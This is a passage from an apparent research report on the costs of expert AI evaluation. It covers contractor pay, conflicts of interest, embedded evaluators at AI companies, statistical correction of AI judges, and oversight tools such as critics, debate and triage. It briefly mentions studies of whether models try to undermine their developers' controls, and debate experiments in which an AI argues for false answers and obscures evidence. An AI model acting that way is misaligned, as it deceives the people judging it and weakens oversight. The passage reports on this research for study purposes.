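Mercor, another company that supplies experts to AI developers, advertises average pay of $86 an hour and pays its experts about $2 million a day, according to Fortune (2026). It told Fortune that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025.

The table compares Mercor's listed rates from January 2026 with figures from other sources. The OpenAI rate comes from The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. The medical figures come from 23 doctors who reported their own pay in Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation*. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites the rate for oncologists.

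| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Programmers attempting METR's tasks | At least $50 |
| Biology and social science PhDs | $60 to $70 |
| Finance experts | $70 to $80 |
| Specialists answering PhD-level questions for OpenAI | $100 |
| Doctors | Median $170, range $100 to $420 |
| Oncologists labelling data | Up to $500 |

These rates leave out the recruiting company's share. Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, puts Mercor's payments to contractors at 60 to 70 percent of its gross revenue, so an average hour costs the customer about $123 to $143. At those prices, grading one model on GDPval would cost between $243,000 and $284,000, compared with $99,000 at $50 an hour. To avoid the markup, an evaluator would have to find and vet experts itself.

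There is little evidence on how pay has changed. Mozibox's survey had a median of $190 from 19 doctors in February 2026 and $170 from 23 in April, but the two medians can't show a trend because some of the earlier entries must have changed or disappeared. The mean fell from $208 to $188, and four new responses could have caused that drop only if they averaged less than $100, the lowest rate in the survey.

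Scarce expertise isn't always well paid. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) describes a severe shortage of people who can judge AI output in many African languages, and finds that they are often paid poorly or not at all. Pay depends on whether someone with money wants the judgment. AI companies will pay for a cardiologist's opinion because they hope to sell medical products. Less money goes to evaluation in a language with few wealthy speakers, even when very few people can do the work.

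### Competition from training data

Grading a legal brief against a rubric is the same work whether the score goes into a benchmark or back into training. Mercor hires for both purposes. Its *Business Domain Expert* listing offers $60 to $80 an hour for an evaluation pilot in which 25 people each complete a task and then rank five models' attempts at it. Its *Expert Model Trainer* listing offers lawyers, doctors, consultants and academics $50 to $140 an hour. The ranges overlap, but the top rate is much higher for training.

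OpenAI's training questions took about two hours each, so a specialist paid $100 an hour earned about $200 per question. Humanity's Last Exam, which collected questions through a contest, also paid an average of $200 per published question, but most contributors won nothing. Specialists who can earn $200 for every question they write have less reason to enter a contest.

Mercor buys far more work than evaluators do. At $86 an hour, the $2 million it pays out in a day buys about 23,000 hours. All the human attempts behind METR's 2025 time-horizon paper took 2,529 hours, about 11 percent of that. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, took about 2,095 person-hours to develop. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, slightly less than Mercor's daily payout. Some of Mercor's work is evaluation, and these figures don't show how much the demand for training data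 has raised pay. But someone who needs a few thousand hours has to accept roughly the rate set by larger customers.

The overlap also creates conflicts of interest. Sacra's *Mercor turns hiring engine into benchmarking* explains that Mercor can use the same pool of experts to write benchmarks, grade outputs and produce training data. A company that sells training data gains when its own benchmark shows that models are bad at something its experts could teach. An expert who writes test questions one month may also write similar training questions the next, even under a confidentiality agreement, because they still remember the test questions.

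Developers have their own reasons to influence tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* adds this to its model by letting a company spend money to shift a benchmark towards tasks that suit its systems. That spending becomes more worthwhile as more depends on the scores. The company can influence which tasks the benchmark includes and when its makers retire them, without changing the scoring.

### Whether the benefits keep pace

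Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that if every benchmark were saturated, the one team with a working test would have something extremely valuable. If the benefits of evaluation keep up with its costs, budgets are better judged relative to AI companies' revenue, as Burnham suggests, than in dollars alone.

By that standard, expert evaluation looks affordable. At 0.1 percent, every $10 billion of annual revenue would provide $10 million, enough for five trials at Active Site's price. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Spread evenly, either company's $1 billion would pay for about a hundred such trials a year. Independent evaluators have worked with much smaller sums, such as the $220,000 of computing that Epoch AI used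 on FrontierMath Erdős.

Burnham and Adamczewski are probably right that valuable information is worth paying more for, but this doesn't settle who should pay. A reliable warning about a dangerous model might be worth billions to the public but have negative value for the company that built it. The revenue comparison shows what the industry could afford, whereas the share α in *The Benchmark Ceiling* determines how much a private producer will spend. The paper therefore calls for public funding of evaluation, as governments already fund measurement standards. Britain funds some evaluation through AISI, a government body.

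### What more money cannot speed up

Extra money speeds up some kinds of work more than others. Adamczewski was the main experienced engineer on MirrorCode and thought the project would have gone much faster with three such engineers. Mathematicians can write problems for Epoch AI's Open Problems in parallel, but Burnham reviews every one himself, so hiring more writers eventually only leaves more problems waiting for his review.

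Suppose a benchmark takes four months to write and two to review, and adding writers shortens only the writing. Tripling the number of writers would cut the total from six months to about three months and ten days. With unlimited writers, it would still take two months. Adding reviewers might help, but they would have to apply the same standards, and agreeing on those takes time.

Part-time work causes a similar delay. Fortune reports that some of Mercor's contractors work ten hours a week and others 40 or more. At ten hours a week, one attempt at a 160-hour task takes 16 weeks, nearly as long as METR's time horizon recently took to double. Higher pay might persuade someone to take leave from their job, but a surgeon or a judge can't easily drop existing commitments, whatever the pay.

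Money can't shorten the years of practice that produce an elite evaluator, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues, but companies can quickly recruit people who are already qualified. The premiums at micro1 suggest that many professionals will take extra work for somewhat more than their usual pay. The shortage is more serious in fields with few specialists. Marivate adds that communities that outsiders have exploited for language data may want control over how their data is used before they take part. Building trust with these communities takes time, even with a generous budget.

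### Evaluators inside the companies

Governments are increasing demand for evaluators through Illinois's annual audits, which begin in 2028, and California's registry of auditors. Annual audits would need permanent staff, but many of the people who now evaluate frontier models do so between other projects.

The companies' own promises took effect sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". Leading AI companies also signed a White House accord that month, agreeing to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

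Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying it directly for the work. According to Tom's Guide, the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it still has an interest in keeping the partnership.

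In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits use their own funding. This protects their independence, but donors' budgets then limit how closely the nonprofits can examine a company with far more money.

OpenAI's programme began after a dispute about contact with outsiders. In October, the company fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's copy of a CNBC report, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of the men described a climate of fear, which OpenAI disputed.

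On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest commitment with published staffing, in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's controls. Those 24 person-months are nearly 30 times the 18 person-days that the Hugging Face investigators spent at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, so it now has work at both companies.

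At Mercor's average rate, Apollo Research's 24 person-months would cost about $360,000, which OpenAI could easily afford. Access is harder to get. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

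Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He quotes Apollo Research's explanation that it can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the findings. He also thinks that Goodfire's work, the fourth organisation's, looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

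Deep access doesn't guarantee that the public sees the evidence. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on a separate review, for which Anthropic had supplied internal data and interviews with staff. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying that the details could help others speed up their own development, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

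## Replacing expert graders with AI judges

Evaluators who can't find enough specialists can have an AI judge grade the answers instead. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes three ways to do this. The judge can pick the better of two answers, score each answer separately, or grade using a reference answer. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of models, so comparing 20 models with each other means judging 190 pairs. Scoring answers separately takes fewer judgments, but it may miss small differences, and the scores can change when the evaluator switches judges.

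If an AI judge is too lenient, collecting more of its scores doesn't remove the error. Yet according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluators either treat the judge's scores as the truth or rely on rough fixes, such as combining the results of several prompts. They could correct the error more reliably with a sample of expert verdicts, or labels.

### Correcting the judge with expert labels

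Suppose an AI judge grades 5,000 answers and passes 70 percent of them. Experts and the judge both grade another 200 answers, chosen at random. The judge passes 72 percent of these and the experts pass 64 percent, so the judge appears to be eight points too lenient. Subtracting those eight points from the original 70 percent gives a corrected score of 62 percent.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Let *J* be the judge's score for an answer and *E* the expert's, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the judge alone grades *N* answers and both grade *n* others, the estimate and its variance are:

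estimate = (1/N) Σ J + (1/n) Σ (E − J)

variance = Var(J)/N + Var(E − J)/n

The first sum covers the *N* answers and the second covers the *n*. The judge's average error enters the two sums with opposite signs, so it cancels out on average. The variance measures how much the estimate would change between random samples. When AI scores are nearly free, *N* can be very large and the first part of the variance almost disappears. The second part depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. The formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) show that Var(E − J) is the rate of disagreement minus the square of the judge's average error.

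This correction does not always reduce the number of expert labels needed. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a strict judge passes 60 of those 80 and rejects all 20 wrong ones. The judge disagrees with the experts on 20 percent of answers, and its average score is 20 points too low, so the variance of the difference between expert and judge scores, Var(E − J), is 0.2 − 0.2² = 0.16. The variance of the expert scores alone is also 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

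The evaluator can do better by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight *w* in both sums. With unlimited AI scores, the variance becomes:

[Var(E) − 2w Cov(E, J) + w² Var(J)] ÷ n

The variance is smallest when *w* = Cov(E, J)/Var(J), which gives Var(E)(1 − r²)/n, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. For the strict judge, the best weight is 0.5 and r² is 0.375. The variance per label falls from 0.16 to 0.10, so 625 expert labels with the judge give the same precision as 1,000 without it.

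In general, the judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that no unbiased method can do better with the same scores. The table shows the effect for an evaluator who would otherwise buy 1,000 expert labels at $100 each.

| Correlation r | r² | Labels needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
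| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 750 | $75,000 |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 500 | $50,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 190 | $19,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 98 | $9,800 |

Unlimited AI scores would require unlimited answers to grade, and hard questions are scarce. If the AI judge alone grades N answers and experts label n others, r² in the formula is multiplied by N/(N + n). When r² is 0.5 and N is 5,000, the evaluator needs about 550 expert labels, compared with 500 if AI scores were unlimited. When N is only 500, the evaluator needs about 810.

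### Why the saving is at most twofold

When the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, r² can't exceed one half. The theorem applies when 0.5 ≤ *a* ≤ *b*, where *a* is the share of answers on which the judge agrees with the experts and *b* is the share of the model's answers that are right. Dorner and colleagues prove it by maximising r² over every possible pattern of judge errors, but a shorter argument gives the same limit.

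Someone who sees only the judge's verdict can guess the expert's verdict in four ways. Following the judge has an error rate of 1 − *a*, and always guessing "right" has an error rate of 1 − *b*. Always guessing "wrong" and always contradicting the judge each have an error rate of at least one half. Since *a* is no greater than *b*, no strategy has an error rate below 1 − *b*.

Now take all the answers that received the same verdict from the judge, and let *u* be the share that are really right. The variance within this group is *u*(1 − *u*), and the best guess is wrong at a rate equal to the smaller of *u* and 1 − *u*. The larger of the two is at least a half, so the variance is at least half the error rate. Averaged over both verdicts, the remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − *b*)/2. It also equals Var(E)(1 − r²), and Var(E) is *b*(1 − *b*), so:

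1 − r² ≥ 1/(2b)

The factor is therefore at most 2*b*, which is below two for any model that makes mistakes. For a model that scores 80 percent, the limit is 1.6, which the strict judge reaches. A judge that passed every answer would agree with the experts just as often, on 80 percent of answers, but would save nothing.

The theorem also requires both the experts and the judge to give pass-or-fail verdicts. Experts must label a random sample of answers, drawn independently from the same population as the rest. The method must be unbiased and use only the scores, without modelling how they depend on the content of each question. Dorner and colleagues also exclude rates of exactly 0 or 1, so the strict judge is a limiting case. They extend the limit to judges that give probabilities, but only for the weighted correction described above. The limit concerns the number of labels, so it doesn't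 apply to tools that help a person reach each verdict faster.

In the experiments, most savings were smaller than the limit. Leading models from 2024 judged other models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. With pass-or-fail scores, the savings factor exceeded two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Newer judges are more accurate, but the limit still applies when they grade equally capable models, because it depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades.

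At best, the evaluator with the $100,000 bill would still need 500 labels, which would cost $50,000. The judge may be too lenient with one model and too strict with another, so the next model needs a new sample of labels. Halving the cost once also offsets only one doubling. In the invented example from the start of the report, the monthly cost of grading would rise 4.5-fold instead of ninefold.

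### Judges with an advantage over the model

A judge can save more when it is clearly more accurate than the model. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge's error rate is at least ε times the model's, where ε is at most 1, the limit rises to 2/ε. A judge with a tenth of the model's error rate could therefore cut 1,000 labels to as few as 50, at a cost of $5,000. This is useful for testing small, cheap models, but nobody has a judge that much more accurate than the newest frontier model.

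Evaluators can instead give the judge information that the model lacks. The small model that scores Humanity's Last Exam only has to decide whether two short answers match, which is far easier than answering the question. Test results also help, because a judge that can see a program crashed doesn't need to find the fault in its code. A rubric divides a hard judgment into many easier ones. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that reach a verdict through explicit checks like these.

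Experts still have to write the answer key or rubric that an AI judge uses. Using an AI judge saves money if many systems attempt the same tasks, but any mistake in the key or rubric affects every score.

### Rubrics that experts write once

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, uses this approach on a large scale. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 rubric criteria, which GPT-4.1 applies to each model's responses. At one minute per criterion, a doctor would need 809 hours to grade one model. That would cost about $138,000 at $170 an hour, the median rate doctors reported for AI work.

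OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. *Evaluating AI models for healthcare with HealthBench* reports that the comparison covered 34 "consensus criteria" and that GPT-4.1 ranked in the top half of the human graders in every theme. GPT-4.1 may be less reliable on the thousands of criteria written for individual conversations, because those are probably harder to apply than criteria that doctors agree on.

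*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) required more expert work per task. It tests AI agents on reproducing 20 machine-learning papers. The researchers wrote each rubric with one of the paper's original authors, which took several weeks per paper from the first reading to final approval. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, each small enough for an expert who knows the paper to check in under 15 minutes.

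Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours. At 20 hours and $50 an hour, it would cost $1,000, compared with $66 for a judge running on OpenAI's o3-mini. In the main experiment, six models tried each of the 20 papers three times, for a total of 360 attempts. By the same estimate, grading them all by hand would have cost $360,000, while the AI judge cost about $24,000. If each paper's rubric took five days of an expert's time, the 20 rubrics would add $40,000, or about $111 per attempt.

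To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand. The o3-mini judge graded 83 percent of the requirements correctly. The larger o1 model reached 84 percent but cost $830 per attempt. The o3-mini judge's 17 percent error rate is high for the correction described above. Such a judge can reduce the number of expert labels by a factor of at most 2.9, whatever score the agent gets, by the same argument that gives the twofold limit.

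The judge's errors matter less when an attempt is very poor. The best agent in the main experiment scored 21 percent, and even a rough grade is enough to show that it was far from reproducing the papers. If two later agents scored 88 and 91 percent, the same judge could easily put them in the wrong order. Starace and colleagues expect judges to improve, but they must improve as fast as the agents to remain useful.

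For *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann et al., 2026), investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers created 480 tasks. The best agent completed 24 percent of them. Mercor, which built the benchmark, published all the tasks, rubrics and reference outputs, so anyone can check whether a judge applies the rubrics correctly. But developers can also train their models on the published material.

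A judge can apply a rubric perfectly and still miss poor work, which is why the Remote Labor Index dropped rubrics. Even if a judge agrees with experts on each criterion, someone still has to check that work meeting all the criteria is good.

### Agreement with specialists

AI judges agree with experts most when the criteria are factual. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, has rubrics that specify computed values, tolerances, required fields and formatting rules. Its AI judge agreed with a human rater 96.2 percent of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 99.8 percent.

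Comparing whole pieces of work is much harder. GDPval's automated grader agreed with a human expert 66 percent of the time, five points less than two experts agreed with each other. The difference in accuracy is larger. By the earlier estimate, each expert is right about 82 percent of the time. If the grader's mistakes are independent of the experts' mistakes, it must be right about 75 percent of the time to agree with them at that rate. It would then make about 40 percent more mistakes than an expert.

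A free grader of this quality saves little expert work. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, 66 percent agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.32 if errors are equally common in both directions. Evaluating the model would then take about 900 expert labels to correct the grader, instead of 1,000 without it. Even a second expert working for free would reduce the number only to about 820, because disagreements between experts weaken the correlation. The automated grader would save about $10,000 of the $99,000 cost of grading one model on GDPval.

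*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used AI to both write and apply the rubrics. Independent human graders produced their own rubrics and scores before reviewing the AI's. They rated all the AI's rubrics and 96 percent of its grading as acceptable or mainly acceptable, yet the AI's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with theirs. People seem to accept a wide range of grades as reasonable, so their approval is weak evidence that the AI's grade is accurate.

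| Benchmark | Judge and experts | Experts with each other | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | 96.2% same verdict | 99.8% | About 170 |
| GDPval | 66% same preference | 71% | About 900 |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | 40% within ten points | 46.7% | About 710 |

The last column is a rough guide. It treats *MKA*'s kappa of 0.911, which measures agreement beyond chance, and the rank correlation of 0.54 as if they were values of *r*. It also assumes that labels are independent, although labels for several criteria often come from the same answer.

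Older models did badly at specialist labelling. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on 1,000 examples from finance, law and biomedicine that experts had already labelled. The four models without extended reasoning averaged between 63 and 69 percent accuracy, and none of them exceeded 48 percent on one legal dataset. Asking them to reason step by step lowered their average accuracy. The two reasoning models did only slightly better. Current models are probably much better at this, but the work they would have to judge has also become harder.

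### Bias and shared errors

Earlier studies cited by Dorner and colleagues found that models prefer their own outputs, and prefer longer answers and lists regardless of quality. The AI judge that Arnal and colleagues tested on *EuroExec* showed biases already reported in the literature. Self-preference is a particular concern for HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 graded its own responses along with those of other models. Specific criteria leave less room for a general preference, but a judge from another company would be a useful check.

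Some biases have become easier to reduce. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested AI judges for seven biases. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 was more than 95 percent accurate on the tests for following a stated majority opinion, trusting a confident tone, and favouring attractive formatting. For most combinations of model and bias, the best remedy was to have the judge critique its own verdict for the bias and then decide again, though this requires knowing which bias to look for.

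Correcting for a known bias can also make a judge worse. Longer answers are sometimes better, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that adjusting for length helped only when the true ranking didn't also favour longer answers. On the Nectar dataset, the judge identified 58 percent of the top two answers before the adjustment and 52 percent after it. But the "true" ranking there came from GPT-4, which may also overrate long answers, so only expert labels can show whether the longer answers were better.

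Errors that the judge and the model share are harder to detect. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions itself, gets 70 right, and passes any answer that matches its own. One model gets the same 70 right plus ten more. The model and the judge are both wrong on the other 20, and their answers match because there are only two options, so the judge passes 90 of the model's answers when only 80 are right. A better model gets 90 right, including the same 70, but scores lower because the judge passes only 80 of its answers.

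Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on two-option questions when every model is right wherever the judge is right. Expert labels can restore the correct order, but in this case the judge reduces the number needed by at most 11 percent, from 1,000 to 889. Real models don't meet this condition exactly, but the ranking still changed substantially when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which scores 79 percent on MMLU, to judge ten leading models.

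An AI judge can agree with experts at a high rate and still rank models incorrectly. In the worst case, a judge with 96.2 percent agreement would overrate one model by 3.8 points and underrate another by the same amount, reversing a lead of up to 7.6 points. Random errors do far less damage to rankings. In a simulation by Dorner and colleagues, a judge with only 60 percent accuracy but random mistakes preserved the ranking almost perfectly.

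Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. When Tseng and colleagues had three models discuss their labels, accuracy improved and the models ended in almost complete agreement. But this agreement was not a sign that they were right. They sometimes settled on a wrong label even though one of them had started with the right one, and they were unlikely to find a label that none of them had proposed.

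The reference labels used to check an AI judge may also come from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 sets of code, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement between models. Its judges and agents also came from a single model family, so they may share blind spots that only the experts' 15 scores could reveal.

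### Choosing which answers experts label

Experts who check a random sample of an AI judge's grades spend much of their time on answers that the judge almost certainly graded correctly. *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of AI in German tax law, instead gave its experts mainly statements that the judge had given partial credit. Three experts graded about 100 statements, including 20 that all three graded to measure disagreement. This is a good way to find the judge's mistakes, but the judge's error rate on doubtful cases is probably higher than its overall rate.

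Evaluators can avoid this distortion by weighting labels to account for how the answers were sampled. Suppose a judge is unsure about 100 of 1,000 answers. Experts could grade all 100, plus a random tenth of the other 900, for a total of 190 labels. Counting each of the 90 randomly sampled labels ten times keeps the estimate unbiased. How many labels this saves depends on how well the judge's uncertainty predicts its errors. Dorner and colleagues tried a related method, correcting the judge separately in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged stronger models, the correction did not reduce the number of labels needed by more than half in any subject.

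Unell and colleagues instead ask how many labels an evaluator needs to find out whether a judge is reliable. Their method, Metric Match, has several other AI models score every answer and measures how closely the judge's scores correlate with theirs. It then draws 20 random subsets of the answers and picks the one where this correlation is closest to that of the whole set. Experts label only that subset.

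On average, Metric Match needed 32.5 percent fewer labels than random selection for the same accuracy, but it beat random selection in only 54 percent of individual trials. In a medical example, 25 labels chosen by Metric Match were as accurate as 50 chosen at random, which saves $1,041.67 at five minutes per label and $500 an hour. The advantage also depends on the other models disagreeing with the judge in roughly the same places as the experts. If all the models make the same mistakes as the judge, the chosen subset may contain few of the answers on which the experts would have disagreed with it.

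## AI tools that help experts check work

An AI assistant is meant to help an expert reach a verdict more quickly or accurately, for example by marking the suspicious clauses in a contract before a lawyer reads it, whereas an AI judge replaces the expert's verdict. Researchers call such assistance scalable oversight when it is meant to let people supervise AI work that they couldn't fully judge unaided. The roughly twofold limit on what an AI judge can save doesn't apply to assistants, because they change how long each expert verdict takes rather than how many are needed.

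Better accuracy can save money too. By the earlier estimate, one GDPval grader is right about 82 percent of the time, and a majority of three is right 92 percent of the time. A tool that raised a single grader's accuracy to 92 percent would let one grader replace three, cutting the grading cost by two-thirds even if that grader worked no faster.

### Critics that point out flaws

An AI critic lists possible errors in an answer, and a person decides which are real. OpenAI built an early critic for code, CriticGPT, from a GPT-4 model. It quotes a passage and attaches a comment to it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained it. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded their changes. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the critic to write the kind they rated highly.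 Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience also wrote critiques. Each critique took about 50 minutes, which would cost $42 at $50 an hour. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors who didn't know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones 63 percent of the time.

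Some contractors started from a draft critique by CriticGPT, and they kept or deleted its comments more often than they added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone. Compared with CriticGPT's critiques, theirs contained fewer invented bugs but were no more comprehensive, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms. These comparisons measured the quality of the critiques but not the time saved.

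False alarms can easily use up any time saved. If an AI critic cuts a 50-minute review to 25 minutes, but the reviewer needs five minutes to dismiss each false criticism, five false criticisms cancel the saving. In research mathematics, dismissing one could take hours. McAleese and colleagues found that shorter critiques reported fewer nonexistent bugs but also missed more real ones.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24 percent of cases found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers without critiques rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6 percent of the time. Part of this difference comes from selection rather than better reviewing, because the group reviewed with critiques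 included only answers the critic had flagged.

The critic and the ChatGPT models in the study started from the same trained model, so they may overlook the same errors. The main tests couldn't have revealed this because they used bugs that people had planted and errors that a person had already noticed, not natural errors that both people and the critic miss. The AI-assisted audit of FrontierMath found many errors that human reviewers had probably overlooked, but it can't show how many the AI tools also missed.

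### Debates before a human judge

In a debate, two AI models defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who may know little about the subject reads their arguments and picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, assuming that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it.

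Several early experiments used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), studies from 2023 and 2024 found that judges were less accurate with a single consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with debaters. Many human judges went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. But a consultant forced to defend wrong answers is a weak comparison for debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a fairer design, in which a second model may agree or disagree with the proposed answer.

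Experiments that hide the story from the judge are also a poor model of expert grading, because an expert can read the whole report. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when judges and debaters had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and adds an experiment with newer models.

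In one experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Non-experts recruited online judged the debates, choosing between a true and a false statement before and after each one. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

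Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the judges ended only slightly above chance. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by about nine points, which is only slightly more than one standard error for groups of about 90 and 80 people, the sizes that the percentages imply. If such judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote of about 35 of them would match one GDPval grader's 82 percent. Their mistakes probably won't be independent if they have all read the same misleading argument. The best voting method in the experiment reached 65 percent.

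Evaluators can't reliably avoid the problem by using an AI judge. When the judges' instructions included no beliefs about the topic, GPT-5.2's score rose from 85 to 90 percent after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

Debate has stronger support in theory. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose an answer comes from a long calculation. One debater writes down every step, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation has *s* elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. The first log₂(*s*) bits locate the disputed step, and the last three give its result and its two inputs. The judge reads about 23 bits for a calculation with a million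 steps and about 33 for one with a billion.

If expert grading worked this way, harder tasks would cost little more to grade, since doubling a task's length would add only one bit for the judge to check. But the theorem assumes ideal debaters, a judge who never errs, and work that divides into steps with definite right answers. A formal proof comes close to meeting the last condition, but a business plan doesn't. The verdict also depends on a single check, so a judge who misjudges 18 percent of disputed steps can get 18 percent of verdicts wrong.

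*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a related objection to methods that break a task into parts. Some parts will still require judgments on which experts disagree, so dividing the task helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

In triage, an AI system decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. For each sentence, an AI rater searched the web and gave a verdict 50 times. Its final answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave that verdict.

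People took over when the confidence was 62 percent or lower, which was the case for 280 sentences, or 15 percent.

| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI rater alone | 87.7% |
| Triage, with unaided people | 89.3% |
| Triage, with people shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The human raters were not specialists and did worse than the AI overall. But on the 280 doubtful sentences, their majority vote was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the AI. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on these same sentences, so triage would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

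Cutting the number of sentences people rate by 85 percent, to 280, would cut their hours by only 74 percent, because the later ratings took longer. In the first round, people made 25.2 ratings an hour and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, so covering all the sentences took about 419 hours. Later raters, who saw only doubtful sentences and mostly had an AI assistant, made about 14.2 ratings an hour. At that speed, and with the same number of ratings per sentence, 280 sentences would take 108 hours.

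Triage also misses mistakes that the AI makes confidently. The AI rater was wrong on about 236 sentences, but only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people checked, so more than half of its errors would have gone unchecked. Even if experts had judged all 280 correctly, the combined accuracy would have been at most 93.5 percent.

The amount of work left for people therefore depends on how well a system's confidence predicts its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's tasks and 29.6 percent of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

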